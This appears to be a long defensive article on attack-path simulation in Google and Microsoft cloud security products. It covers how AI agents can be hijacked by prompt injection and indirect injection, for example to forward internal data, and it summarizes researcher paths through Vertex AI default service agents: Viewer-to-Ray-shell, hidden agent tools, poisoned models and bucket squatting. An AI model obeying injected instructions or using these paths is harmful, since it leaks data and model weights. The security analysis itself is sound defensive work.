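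A customer marks assets by writing configurations that select them by type, location or label. Until then, Risk Engine uses a default set. The treatment of AI resources in that set varies:

| Resource | Can the customer mark it? | In the default set? | Can a data scan set its priority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deployed AI agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Storage bucket | Yes | Yes | Yes |
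| Vertex AI dataset | Yes | Only if a scan finds sensitive data | Yes |
| Training pipeline | Yes | No | No |
| Feature store | Yes | No | No |

Vertex AI is Google's service for building and running models. A feature store holds the processed inputs that models use. Registered models joined the default set only in June 2025.

Everything in the default set has low priority unless Google's scanner finds sensitive data in it. The scanner can raise the priority of a bucket of medical records, but not that of a registered model. The two models above would therefore score 0.3 each by default, however much they cost to train. A company that keeps its weights as files in a bucket also has to consider the bucket's priority, since a scan for sensitive data may not flag the weights as valuable.

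The default set also stops applying as soon as one customer configuration matches an asset. If a security team marks only its payment database, the database gets a proper score, but the company's models, which were in the default set, no longer get one.

The set can hold no more than 1,000 assets for each cloud provider. If more match, Risk Engine removes the lowest-priority ones first and spreads the remaining cuts across resource types. It alerts customers when a set they configured is too large, but not when the default set is. If a company has thousands of buckets and models and uses the default set, Risk Engine could leave some of the models out of the simulation without warning.

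In March 2026, Google introduced improved heuristics for choosing default assets, based on common terms in names and labels. Risk Engine scores resources that seem to be for testing or development last, so it might leave a bucket of finished weights named "test-run-7" until the end. Such names can be misleading, as the earlier case of the customer with the "test" service account showed.

### How continuous the testing is

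pandamoose describes Risk Engine as "continuously simulating attacks" and contrasts it with human red teams, whose results can quickly become outdated. According to Google Cloud, the simulations run about every six hours. They take longer in large organisations, though they always run at least once a day. Creating, changing or deleting a resource doesn't trigger a new run.

Even on this schedule, an administrator's mistake, such as accidentally opening a training machine to the internet, will exist for an average of three hours before the next run, assuming runs are exactly six hours apart. With one run a day, the average is 12 hours. The time each run takes adds to this delay.

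Short-lived resources are even harder to capture. Suppose Risk Engine models the environment as it is at one moment, and a company runs a training cluster for two hours, starting at a time unrelated to the simulation schedule. A simulation that runs every six hours would miss the cluster two times out of three, and a daily one would miss it 11 times out of 12. Parisel's software identities, which gained extra rights only occasionally, would cause the same problem.

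The simulation may still show some of the danger after the cluster is gone, because the cluster's service account and the buckets usually still exist and the virtual attacker may reach that account another way. But it won't show paths that depend on the cluster's own public address or outdated software.

In 2023, Nydrén criticised competing tools for relying on static snapshots. Risk Engine avoids some of those tools' drawbacks because it works inside Google Cloud and doesn't send a copy of the configuration to another company. Its results are still a series of snapshots, however, so a new finding has no score until the next run, and a repaired one keeps its old score until then.

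Customers also have to check for score changes themselves because, according to Google Cloud, a change can't trigger a message through Pub/Sub, the service they would ordinarily use to notify other programs. A score that rises from 0 to 6 overnight may go unnoticed until someone opens the console. The simulations don't run if an organisation has more than 26 million active assets or 250 million active findings.

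### Attacks outside the simulation

The virtual attacker always comes from the internet, so the scores leave out employees and contractors who misuse their access. The simulation includes an outsider who phishes an engineer but not an engineer who decides to sell a model's weights, though both may use the same permissions. A model that only 20 employees can reach, all with strong logins, could score zero even though any of them could copy it.

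The simulation also leaves out zero-days, which are flaws attackers can exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Scanners can't list flaws that nobody has reported, but MulVAL let an administrator add a hypothetical flaw and see its consequences.

Since June 2025, Risk Engine has also ignored published vulnerabilities with no known exploitation activity, using information from analysts at Mandiant, Google's threat intelligence company. It gives more weight to vulnerabilities that attackers exploit widely than to those the analysts only expect them to exploit, and it leaves all others out of the simulation.

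For most companies this is a reasonable way to shorten the list. Attackers never use most published flaws, and treating every flaw as equally dangerous would produce too many paths, as MulVAL did. It is less reasonable for a company whose model weights might attract a well-funded intruder, who could write the first exploit for a flaw that has been public for months. The scores would not reflect that path.

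A customer can unintentionally remove an attack path from the simulation by muting a finding. Security teams mute findings when they have accepted the risk or are tired of seeing them, and the simulation has excluded muted findings since June 2025. If the team mutes the finding for the flaw in the notebook's login page, the virtual attacker can no longer use that flaw, but a real attacker still can.

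Coverage also depends on the kind of resource. Google Cloud lists the scanners whose findings Risk Engine can score, and they mainly cover virtual machines and Kubernetes, a system for running containers. Google has separate scanners for the packages that notebooks load and for the software inside deployed agents, but neither is on the list. Several of the predefined rules deal with vulnerable agents, which partly fills this gap.

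Risk Engine's model can be wrong even about resources it covers. In September 2025, Google corrected how it modelled subnets (sections of a customer's network). Google Cloud said the change made attack paths more accurate and that customers with certain configurations might see significant changes in their scores. Those customers had presumably been working from faulty paths before the correction. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Google also added paths through three more services, including one that builds software from source code. A customer whose score rose after one of these updates may already have been exposed before it.

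Google warns that a score of zero means only that the latest run found no path, not that there is no risk. An asset may have no score because it is outside the high-value set, is of an unsupported type, or is newer than the latest run. Both a zero and a missing score can look reassuring on a dashboard.

### Amazon and Microsoft clouds

Security Command Center can also simulate attacks on a customer's resources in Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, but it runs a separate simulation for each. Suppose a developer has left a Google service account key on an Amazon machine. An intruder who breaks into the machine can use the key to read model weights stored with Google. The Amazon simulation can show that the machine is exposed, and the Google simulation can show what an intruder could do with the key, but neither includes the move from the Amazon machine to Google's cloud.

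Coverage of AI services is also uneven across clouds. For Google's own platform, the Google Cloud documentation lists models, datasets, training pipelines and deployed agents. For Amazon, it lists virtual machines, buckets, databases, functions and other general services, but neither SageMaker nor Bedrock. The Microsoft list has no dedicated AI service either. A customer can mark an Amazon bucket that holds model weights as a high-value asset and learn that an exposed virtual machine leads to it, but would not see a path through a SageMaker notebook whose role has more permissions.

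This multicloud coverage may not last in its present form. Customers can mark assets on other clouds as high-value only in the Enterprise tier, according to Google Cloud's *Define and manage your high-value resource set*. Detecting toxic combinations on those clouds also requires that tier, according to Google Cloud's overview. In May 2026, Google announced that it will shut down the Enterprise tier on or after May 21, 2027, and move customers to the Premium tier by default (Google Cloud, *Deprecations and shut down features*). Wiz, which Google has acquired, remains available for Amazon's, Microsoft's and Oracle's clouds, according to Techzine's *Google Cloud expands its AI security capabilities through Wiz integration* (2026). Google may expect customers with several clouds to use Wiz instead.

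### Testing the way in

Each attack path that Risk Engine reports still rests on the assumption that its first flaw can be exploited on the real machine. In June 2026, Google released an early version of External Exposure, a separate service that tests this. It looks for a customer's assets that the internet can reach and tries to identify the software on each. It then tests whether known vulnerabilities, unsafe settings and weak or default passwords can actually be exploited, according to Google Cloud's *Use the External Exposure service to detect exposed resources*.

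On the notebook server, such a test could show whether an outsider can actually get in through the flaw in the login page, if the service has a test for that flaw. The token theft and the copying of the weights would still be simulated.

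## Microsoft Defender for Cloud: checking from outside and including AI agents

Microsoft was checking the start of attack paths from outside its customers' clouds about nine months before Google released External Exposure. In September 2025, Microsoft changed Defender for Cloud, its security product for Azure, Amazon and Google customers, so that every cloud attack path begins outside the organisation and depends on a weakness an attacker could exploit. Some customers now see an empty attack path page. Microsoft has also added AI agents to the search, although an attacker may be able to take over an agent just by giving it misleading text.

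### How Defender finds a path

Defender for Cloud records a customer's resources, permissions, network connections and known vulnerabilities in its cloud security graph. A proprietary algorithm scans the graph for entry points that an outsider could exploit, then searches for a route from each one to a high-value asset, which Microsoft calls a critical asset.

Customers can also query the graph themselves. Microsoft's *Detect internet exposed IP addresses* shows how to find IP addresses that route traffic to a virtual machine and on which an outside scan has found something. This query identifies only the beginning of a possible attack, and the path search connects it to the rest.

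Microsoft's training unit *Identify attack paths and choke points* uses a fictional company, Contoso Healthcare, as its example. An attacker breaks into a vulnerable virtual machine that is open to the internet, moves to a storage account shared by several services, and from there reaches an Azure OpenAI service with access to patients' health data. The shared storage account is a chokepoint. Defender lists the fixes that would break the path separately from those that would only make the attack harder.

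Defender's search can also cross from one cloud to another, which Google's Risk Engine can't do. According to Microsoft's *AI security posture management*, the analysis covers cases where data and computing resources are spread over Azure, AWS and Google Cloud. Since November 2025, however, Defender has shown paths that depend on a plain-text key only if the customer has turned on the Defender CSPM plan, which includes attack paths, for both the machine that holds the key and the resource the key opens.

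### Why Microsoft narrowed the search

Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features* gives two dates for the change, September 9 and September 15, 2025. Before then, Defender also showed many paths that were merely possible or unlikely. Microsoft's *Refining Attack Paths* explains that these sometimes distracted security teams from urgent threats.

Each cloud attack path must now start from something an outsider could use to get in, such as an exposed endpoint, a badly configured access control or a leaked credential. Microsoft also expanded the search to include serverless programs, unprotected code repositories, unmanaged APIs (interfaces programs use to send each other requests) and AI agents.

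### What the outside scan confirms

Defender first reads a resource's configuration to judge whether the internet can reach it. Microsoft says the evidence includes public addresses, load balancers, routes and firewall rules. This analysis can find a machine that has no public address but receives outside traffic through a load balancer. Because the analysis sends no traffic, it can be wrong. For example, a firewall rule may admit requests to a port where no program is listening, or a filter that Defender doesn't detect may block them.

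An active scan tests whether a resource can be reached from outside by contacting it and waiting for a response. Microsoft's *External attack surface management in Defender for Cloud* describes the service used for these scans. The service starts from a customer's known online infrastructure and crawls outward to find related assets. The Defender CSPM plan includes it without a separate licence.

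For the Contoso path, the scan would confirm one link:

| Step in the path | What Defender relies on | Confirmed by an outside scan? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the virtual machine | Network rules and the outside scan | Yes, if the machine responds |
| Exploit the flaw on it | A vulnerability scan | No |
| Move to the shared storage account | Recorded permissions and connections | No |
| Reach the Azure OpenAI service | Recorded permissions and connections | No |

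Exploiting the flaw is the most doubtful of the unconfirmed steps, because the others are based on the cloud provider's own records. The scan Microsoft describes tests only whether an outsider can reach the machine, although Microsoft calls its paths "exploitable". Google's External Exposure also tries some known flaws.

A scan that gets no response is weaker evidence than one that does, because the machine might have been switched off at the time, or its firewall might allow a partner company's addresses but not the scanner's.

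### Paths that no longer appear

Suppose a training job runs under an identity that can read every file of model weights, but Defender finds no way for an outsider to obtain that identity. Defender then does not show the identity's broad rights on any attack path, although an employee or an intruder who has phished an engineer could still misuse them.

Defender treats leaked credentials as an entry point, and Microsoft describes tracing their permissions to see where an attacker could go next. This works only for leaks that Microsoft knows about. Attackers do use stolen identities to get further into cloud environments. Microsoft's *Actionable threat insights* links a group called Storm-3168 to attacks that used compromised service principals (Azure's counterpart to service accounts) to explore customers' environments, delete resources and collect more credentials.

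When Microsoft announced the narrower search, it promised tools for questions such as what would happen if a certain user were compromised. In the same month it released blast radius analysis, which draws possible paths from a chosen resource to critical assets. Microsoft built this into its incident investigation tools, so an analyst is most likely to see it after something has gone wrong. Since November 2025, attack paths have also included compromised OAuth applications, which are programs with permission to act on behalf of a user or organisation.

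Customers can narrow the results further by listing internet addresses they trust. Defender then stops showing attack paths that start from virtual machines exposed only to those addresses. If the company with the notebook server allowed connections only from its partner firm's addresses and marked them as trusted, the server would be much safer. Defender would no longer show the path to the weights, but an intruder in the partner's network could still follow it.

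I expect most security teams to benefit from the narrower list, because a team that can fix only five problems a week needs to know which ones to fix first. But a company worried about its own staff stealing model weights needs the paths Microsoft removed.

### When an empty list is good news

Microsoft's training unit says that a short or empty list of attack paths is "a positive security signal, not a platform issue". But Microsoft's *Overview of attack paths* says that paths might not appear if data is missing or doesn't reflect the organisation's environment, and that they might not be fully representative if the customer lacks some licences or hasn't fully defined its critical assets. Google also says that a score of zero, its equivalent of an empty list, doesn't mean there is no risk.

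How much an empty list should reassure a customer depends on how often Defender finds a path when one exists. Suppose that 40% of companies like this one have a path from the internet to a critical asset, and that Defender never reports a false one. With *d* for the chance that Defender reports a path where one exists, the chance that a company with an empty list has a path anyway is:

0.4 × (1 − *d*) / (0.4 × (1 − *d*) + 0.6)

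| Chance that Defender reports an existing path | Chance of a path despite an empty list |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 0% (no usable data) | 40% |

The training unit is therefore right that an empty list is good news, as long as Defender has some ability to find paths. But the unit is wrong to rule out a platform issue, because a customer with no usable data would see the same empty page. Microsoft's attack path documentation gives no detection rate, so customers can't tell which row applies to them.

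The rate can be lower if the scanner misses the flaw at the entry point, as Nexpose often did in the Swedish exercise, if the customer never marked its model weights as critical, or if Defender does not yet search the type of resource involved. Attack paths for Azure Container Apps and Azure Container Instances, two services that run packaged software, arrived in preview only in June 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features*, so an empty list in May did not rule out an attack path to a training job running on either.

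Data can also go missing without customers knowing. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) reports that a different product, Defender for Cloud Apps, had incomplete data for nine months. Microsoft fixed the problem on November 30, 2025, and disclosed it in March 2026. Any absence of alerts during those nine months could have been due to missing data.

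The number of listed attack paths can fall for reasons unrelated to security. The September 2025 change removed paths, and Microsoft warned that the November rule about plain-text keys might do so as well. A manager tracking the count that autumn could have mistaken the drop for better security. Favorable results also go out of date quickly. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) reports that 1,413 vulnerabilities were disclosed in October 2026 alone and that attackers can exploit new ones within hours.

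The inference is much stronger when a customer has seen a path, repaired it and watched it disappear while nothing else changed. Microsoft's *Identify and remediate attack paths* says the path's removal from the list can take up to 24 hours. A customer whose list has always been empty could build a vulnerable machine in an isolated test account, give it access to a decoy marked as critical, and check whether Defender reports the path. If it doesn't, the customer should look for missing data or settings before trusting the empty list.

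### Models, data and agents in the graph

Defender can include only the AI systems it has detected, and employees can set up a model or an agent without telling the security team. Defender therefore compiles an inventory of application components, data and AI artifacts such as models. Microsoft calls this inventory an AI bill of materials, after manufacturers' parts lists. Defender also checks container images for vulnerable versions of AI libraries such as PyTorch.

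Microsoft's *Enable Defender for Cloud AI security posture management* lists the services that Defender for Cloud searches: Azure OpenAI, Azure AI Foundry, Azure Machine Learning, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Support for Vertex AI left preview in November 2025. Amazon customers have to adjust their account permissions before the AI features work, and missing this step can also leave them with a misleadingly short list. Microsoft lists only its own AI services for internet-exposure analysis, so a public Vertex AI endpoint might not count as an entry point.

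Microsoft added support for agents to Defender for Cloud after support for models. *Microsoft Defender for Cloud Innovations at Ignite 2025* (ElifAlgedik, 2025) announced previews of attack path analysis for agents and a single inventory of them. In November 2026, Microsoft extended its security assessments, also in preview, to agents built on Amazon Bedrock, Google Gemini, Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude. Customers must first connect those platforms to Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents.

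### From a public API to private data

In an example from Microsoft (2026), an attacker uses an internet-exposed API to gain access to an AI agent grounded in sensitive data, meaning the agent consults that data when it answers. Defender's diagram continues to where the data is stored, such as a blob container (Azure's equivalent of a bucket), and lists the steps needed to close the path.

The attacker doesn't need permission to open the container because the agent already has it. Microsoft points out that theft through an agent can blend in with the agent's normal work, while direct database access is easier to log and monitor. The risk is greater if the agent directs other agents, since an attacker who controls it can influence all of them.

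If the agent answers anyone who asks, the attacker can request the data directly. If the agent's instructions forbid sharing it, the attacker may try prompt injection, which means putting instructions into text the agent reads so that it follows them instead of its owner's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides the instructions in something the agent will process later, such as a web page or an email. Microsoft warns that an attacker could use this method to make an email-sending agent forward internal data to an outside address.

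Prompt injection matters more as agents gain the ability to act. If a program only reads and summarises, an injected instruction might bias its summary, but Microsoft (2026) notes that agents can also send messages, create documents and call business systems.

### What a configuration cannot show

Prompt injection can be written as a step in an attack graph, using rules like MulVAL's. These are simplified and are not Microsoft's own:

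```
controls(attacker, G) :- canWrite(attacker, S), reads(G, S), obeys(G).
canRead(attacker, D)  :- controls(attacker, G), mayRead(G, D), canSend(G, attacker).
```

G is an agent, S is a source of text and D is some data. The first rule is that an attacker controls an agent if the attacker can write to a source the agent reads and the agent follows instructions it finds there. The second is that an attacker who controls an agent can read any data the agent is allowed to read and send out.

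A program can look up four of the five conditions the rules assume. The agent's settings show which mailbox it reads, which container it may open and whether it can send email to strangers. No setting records the fifth condition, `obeys(G)`. Whether an agent obeys depends on its model, instructions, any filters and the attacker's wording, and the same agent may refuse an instruction once and follow it the next time.

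Suppose two agents have identical tools and permissions, but one follows a hidden instruction once in 100 attempts and the other once in 10,000. If an attacker sends each agent 300 emails containing hidden instructions, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 95% for the first agent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) and about 3% for the second. A configuration graph would show the same path for both. Real attempts are not fully independent, because 300 copies of the same email may all fail for the same reason, but an attacker can vary the wording.

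Defender estimates the risk of indirect injection from an agent's combination of tools, its configuration and the harm that misuse could do. It flags agents that lack guardrails, and for an agent that is both highly autonomous and highly exposed to injection, it recommends having a person approve actions. Microsoft (2026) also lists ready-made searches for agents that send email to outside mailboxes or to recipients chosen by the AI. These are sensible ways to decide which agents to examine first, but they don't measure how often injections succeed. Measuring that would require attacking the agent many times and repeating the test whenever its model or instructions changed.

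Microsoft also sells protection that works while an agent is running. The company says it inspects prompts, tool calls and tool responses, and can block a risky action before the agent carries it out. Testing is again needed to determine how much this lowers the chance of a successful injection.

Adding agents to the graph partly closes the gap that Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrated with their assistant for sorting security alerts. A search can now follow a path from planted text through an agent to sensitive data. But the attacker in their example wanted a serious incident downgraded, and a search whose only targets are data stores would miss that outcome.

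Microsoft writes that a properly hardened agent "will prevent escalation" even if an attacker finds a way to manipulate it. This is true for data outside the agent's permissions, which no injected text can make it read. But an agent that answers questions about patients needs access to their data. Its owner can reduce what a successful injection can steal by limiting each session to the records of the patient concerned and preventing the agent from emailing strangers.

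## Google's Vertex AI: attack paths through default service identities

Every agent, training job and model endpoint in the cloud runs under an identity. If the customer doesn't choose one, the provider assigns a default. On Vertex AI, the default is often a service agent, an account that Google manages. Since 2024, security researchers have published several attack paths through these default identities. Some of the paths use only permissions that work as Google designed them. They are a hard test for attack-path simulation because they contain no bug that a scanner could report.

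On April 22, 2026, Google made Vertex AI part of a larger product, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google's newer documentation uses the name Agent Runtime for the hosting service that the researchers call Agent Engine.

### How a service agent joins two projects

Code that a customer deploys on Vertex AI usually runs in a tenant project, which Google owns and manages. The code often needs files from the customer's own project, so the machine it runs on has a service agent with rights in that project. Any program on the machine can get the service agent's credentials from the metadata service. The attacker in the Capital One breach also got credentials from a metadata service.

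Anyone who can run code on the machine therefore gains rights that the customer never gave them. Security specialists call this a confused deputy attack, in which a user with few rights misuses a program that has many. In most of the published paths, the attacker uses a minor permission to run code on a managed machine, takes the service agent's token, and uses it to access the customer's data.

### A read-only user on a Ray cluster

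Ray is a software library that spreads AI work over many machines, and Vertex AI can run a Ray cluster for a customer. Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, describe how a user with read-only access could take control of one. They published the work at XM Cyber, a company that sells attack-path software. The path has four steps:

1. The attacker starts with an identity that has the Vertex AI Viewer role. Two of the role's permissions allow a user to list persistent resources, a category that includes Ray clusters, and to see their details.
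2. Google's web console shows this user a link to a shell, a window for typing commands, on the cluster's head node (its main machine). The shell has root access, so the user controls the machine completely.
3. The attacker gets the token of the Custom Code Service Agent, which Vertex AI attaches to the head node automatically.
4. With the token, the attacker reads and writes storage buckets and data in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

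The Viewer role is meant to be read-only, but this path lets someone with that role change data. At a company that trains models, an attacker could copy the weights from a bucket or tamper with the training data.

According to Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a person needs at least the platform's User role to reach a cluster's public endpoint, the address to which Ray programs connect. The researchers instead got in through the console with the Viewer role. An attack graph based on Google's page would therefore have connected the User role to the cluster but missed the connection from the Viewer role.

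When Shparaga and Hasson tested the stolen token, they couldn't use it to move to other service accounts. The Custom Code Service Agent's role includes permission to obtain tokens for those accounts, but the stolen token's access scopes, which limit what it can be used for, blocked IAM operations. A request succeeds only if both the role and the scope allow it, so a search that checks only roles would report unusable paths from the cluster to other accounts.

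The limit may be weaker than it looks, because the attacker can still write to buckets, and some may hold model files or agent code that another workload will load. If the attacker replaced such a file, the other workload might run the attacker's code under its own identity, without any IAM operation. This is an inference, and Shparaga and Hasson don't report trying it.

### From updating an agent to reading its memories

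The second XM Cyber path starts with permission to update an existing agent. An agent's tools are ordinary code, so an attacker with this permission can replace a harmless tool with one that gives them access to the machine it runs on. The researchers hid their malicious code in a currency converter. It ran when they asked the agent a question that required the tool, and a legitimate user's question would also have triggered it.

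Developers normally upload an agent's code through a storage bucket. The researchers found that a public bucket in any account works, so the attacker needs no storage permissions in the victim's project.

On the machine, the attacker obtains the token of another default account, the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. The token lets the attacker read the project's chat sessions, the memories that agents keep between conversations, and files in storage buckets. The account has every permission over these memories, so the attacker could presumably plant false ones too.

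Permission to edit one agent is much narrower than permission to read every bucket in the project, and a company may well give the first to people it would refuse the second. This can therefore count as an escalation, even though anyone allowed to update an agent can replace its code, and that code is supposed to act with the agent's identity.

According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, a developer who deploys an agent with a custom service account needs the Service Account User role on that account, a check similar to `iam:PassRole` in AWS. The XM Cyber path needed no such role for the default account. The default therefore seems to give an attacker broad rights without a check on who may use them.

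### An agent that hands over its own credentials

*Double Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a path to the same service agent through a newly deployed AI agent. One of the AI agent's tools requested the machine's credentials and included them in its reply to the user. The researchers could use these credentials to read all the data in the project's storage buckets.

Developers share ready-made agents, and Unit 42 warns that an attacker could publish one that does useful work but contains a hidden tool. An employee who deployed it would unknowingly give the attacker the service agent's rights.

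The credentials also gave access to some of Google's own storage. The researchers downloaded restricted software images that Agent Engine runs on and found files naming internal Google projects and buckets, but failed to open the one bucket they tried. Google told them that other controls prevent the service agent from altering the images, so an attacker could have studied Google's software but not planted code in it for other customers.

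This token's scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers couldn't narrow them, but the service agent had no permissions in those services by default. The missing permissions stopped the attacker, rather than the scope as on the Ray cluster. If an administrator later gave the agent's account access to a company's documents, the scopes would not prevent an intruder from using that access.

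### The same accounts, found again

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* (2024) had already described an attack that reached the Custom Code Service Agent. The attacker started with permission to create a custom job, which runs the customer's own code as part of tuning a model. The job ran as this service agent, which could read, write, create and delete any storage bucket in the project and read any BigQuery table.

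A second path in the same research led directly to model weights. An attacker publishes a poisoned model, and a data scientist imports and deploys it. Code inside the model then runs under an account that serves predictions. In the test, that account had only read access, but this was enough to copy the other models deployed from the project. The copies included adapters, the extra weights produced by fine-tuning, although Google's console did not let users export the fine-tuned language models themselves. Unit 42 reports that Google fixed both weaknesses.

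The attack in Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* (2026) also used the prediction account. It began in the attacker's own Google Cloud project, with no access to the victim's. When a developer uploaded a model without naming a bucket, Google's Python software for Vertex AI used one with a predictable name. It checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it. An attacker could create that bucket first, receive the victim's model, and swap it for a malicious one before Google's service read it. The attacker had about 2.5 seconds to make the swap, and an automated swap took less than 1.5. Once the victim deployed the model, the attacker's code could take the prediction account's token.

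In that test, the token again gave access to other deployed models, including a complete one with its trained weights. Unit 42 does not explain why this was still possible after the 2024 fixes.

A company that responded to the 2024 research only by restricting who may create custom jobs would still have been exposed to the Ray path. If it had instead given each workload its own account with narrow permissions, an intruder on the Ray cluster would have gained much less. People keep finding new ways to run code on managed machines, so limiting what a machine's identity can do protects against paths that nobody has found yet.

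### What Google fixed and what it left alone

Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", but forwarded their report to the product team to decide whether a fix was needed. After the *Double Agents* research, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers supply their own service account. It also changed the agent deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work.

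Google treated the predictable bucket name as a serious vulnerability. It received the report on March 5, 2026, and completed the fix on April 15 with version 1.148.0 of the Python software. The software now adds a random value to the bucket's name and checks who owns the bucket.

Dialogflow, Google's service for building chatbots, had a similar weakness. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* describes how a user who could edit a chatbot's tools could make one of them send out the service agent's token. The user could then run cloud functions without permission to do so. Tenable reported the weakness in June 2025, and Google marked it as fixed in October.

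This looks much like the XM Cyber path through an updated agent, because in both cases permission to edit a tool leads to a service agent's rights. Google may distinguish the two cases by what the user edits. A Dialogflow user changes a tool's settings, while an Agent Engine developer uploads code, which in Google Cloud normally runs with the identity of its machine. This explanation is a guess, and even if it is correct, the default rights would be just as broad.

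The defaults themselves have changed little:

| Workload | Default identity | What the customer can choose instead |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed agent | Reasoning Engine Service Agent | An identity for that agent alone, or a custom service account |
| Ray cluster | Custom Code Service Agent | A custom service account |
| Deployed model | An account that Google manages | A custom service account |

The entry for agents comes from Google Cloud's documentation as of August 2026. Google Cloud's release notes for the platform mention no change affecting that entry or Ray clusters between then and November 23. An older Google Cloud reference page names the default service account for Ray, and the newer instructions for creating a cluster still describe a custom account as optional. Customers can check whether a Viewer can still open the shell by trying it in a test project.

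Google Cloud tells developers that the default account for deployed models can read model files and that their code shouldn't rely on it for anything else. The account may still have other permissions, and customers can't change any of its permissions.

### Identities that a customer supplies

If an agent uses a custom service account, an attacker can still take the token but can use it only where the customer has granted that account access. For example, an agent that answers questions about one set of documents, stored in a single bucket, could use an account with read access to only that bucket.

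Each agent should also have its own service account. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* explains that a deployed agent can use every resource its service account can use. If ten agents share an account that has access to payroll data because one of them needs it, an attacker who takes over any of the ten can read that data.

Google now recommends agent identity, which gives each agent its own principal. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announced that the feature is generally available for Agent Runtime. The agent starts with permission to call models, write logs, and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes (isolated places for running code). But the developer has to request agent identity when creating the agent.

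Agent identity also makes stolen tokens harder to use. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, a certificate ties the token to the environment where the agent runs, and Google's services reject it if it is used anywhere else, unless the customer has turned this protection off. An intruder running code inside the agent could presumably still use the token there, so the narrower permissions are the more dependable protection against the XM Cyber path.

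### Would a simulation have shown these paths?

The researchers don't report running Google's Risk Engine on their test projects, so what it would have found can only be inferred from its documented rules. Its virtual attacker comes from the internet, is never a legitimate user, and tries only known methods. Finding each path would therefore depend on whether the virtual attacker could reach the starting point and whether anyone had described the next step to the program.

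| Path | Starting point | Could the virtual attacker start there? | Had researchers published the decisive step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer to Ray cluster | An account with the Viewer role | Only by stealing the account | Not before January 2026 |
| Update to an agent | An account that may update agents | Only by stealing the account | In general form, yes |
| Agent with a hidden tool | Code that an employee deploys | Apparently not | In general form, yes |
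| Poisoned model | A model that an employee deploys | Apparently not | Not before 2024 |
| Predictable bucket name | The attacker's own project | Yes | Not before 2026 |

Risk Engine's simulation excludes by design an employee who abuses the Viewer role, so it would never start from that employee, however well it modeled Ray. It can start from an outsider who has stolen the employee's password if the account lacks enforced multi-factor authentication, because Google Cloud lists such accounts among the virtual attacker's entry points. From there, the simulation would miss the Ray path only if it lacked the step from the Viewer role to the shell.

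The decisive step in the agent paths was less novel, since security specialists have long known that code on a cloud machine can use the machine's identity. Risk Engine could have included that general step and applied it to agents, because Google Cloud lists the platform among the services its simulations cover. However, its documentation does not show whether the simulation connects permission to update an agent with the rights of the agent's service account.

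Google's list of entry points does not include a model or agent that an employee downloads and deploys. Google probably excludes this starting point too, although the real attacker in that case is an outsider.

The attack through the predictable bucket name is the clearest case of an unknown step. The attacker starts outside and needs no stolen account, so the rules about starting points don't exclude it. But publication alone might not have been enough to add it to the simulation, because whether the attack worked depended on the version of Google's software on a developer's computer, which a record of the cloud's configuration doesn't necessarily contain.

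A security team can tell these causes apart if its tool lets it choose the attacker's starting point, as KTH's simulations do. The team gives the attacker control of a Viewer account and reruns the search. If the path to the buckets appears, the original search left out that starting point. If it doesn't, the model lacks either the step or the data needed to apply it.

### How a published attack becomes an edge

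Adding a newly discovered step can take little work, because the model often already has the rest of the path. Two general rules cover the end of the Ray path: someone who can run code on a machine can act as its service account, within the token's scopes, and someone acting as a service account can use whatever its permissions allow. The XM Cyber research supplies the missing rule, that an identity that can list and view a project's persistent resources can run code on the head node of any Ray cluster in that project.

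Suppose a project has 60 people with the Viewer role, two Ray clusters and 400 buckets. The new rule adds 120 edges, one from each Viewer to each cluster. Both clusters lead to the same service agent, which can open all 400 buckets. The graph now contains 60 × 2 × 400 = 48,000 paths, even though nothing in the project has changed.

A search that starts from the internet would show only some of these paths. If the virtual attacker could steal only the three accounts that lack a second login factor, the search would find 3 × 2 × 400 = 2,400 paths. Once those three people had set up a second factor, the search would find none, though any of the 60 people could still open the shell.

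The new rule must also include the limit on scopes, because without it the graph would include false paths to other service accounts. Google added a similar condition to its own rules in December 2025, when Risk Engine began to check an organisation's policy on authentication before determining whether an attacker could reach a bucket through a signed URL, a link that gives its holder temporary access (Google Cloud's release notes).

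Security products may take longer to include an attack step that Google considers intended behaviour, because the step has no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for a scanner to look for. As of August 2026, Google Cloud's predefined security rules include seven about an agent's service account, but all seven apply only if the agent also has a high-risk software vulnerability, which the XM Cyber path does not require. None of the rules mentions the Ray shell. The rule about agents deployed from a public bucket might catch one variant of the attack, but perhaps not if the bucket belongs to the attacker's organisation.

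Vendors may have to add such steps more often. Unit 42 used a language model to search Google's code for the bucket weakness, and reports that this kind of analysis once took days but is now much faster.

### Which repair cuts which path

| Path | Repair that breaks it | Repair that limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer to Ray cluster | Remove access to persistent resources from people who don't need it | A narrow service account for the cluster |
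| Update to an agent | Restrict who may update agents | Agent identity or a narrow service account |
| Agent with a hidden tool | Review the code before deploying it | Agent identity or a narrow service account |
| Poisoned model | Check the model before deploying it | Separate projects for testing and production |
| Predictable bucket name | Update the Python software, or name a bucket the company owns | Separate projects for testing and production |

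The first repair requires a new role, because a customer can't delete permissions from Google's Viewer role. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* notes that ready-made roles often contain more permissions than people need, and recommends custom roles. In the example with 60 Viewers, replacing Viewer with a custom role that lacks the two permissions removes all 48,000 paths. If the company instead gives each cluster an account that can open only one bucket, 120 paths remain.

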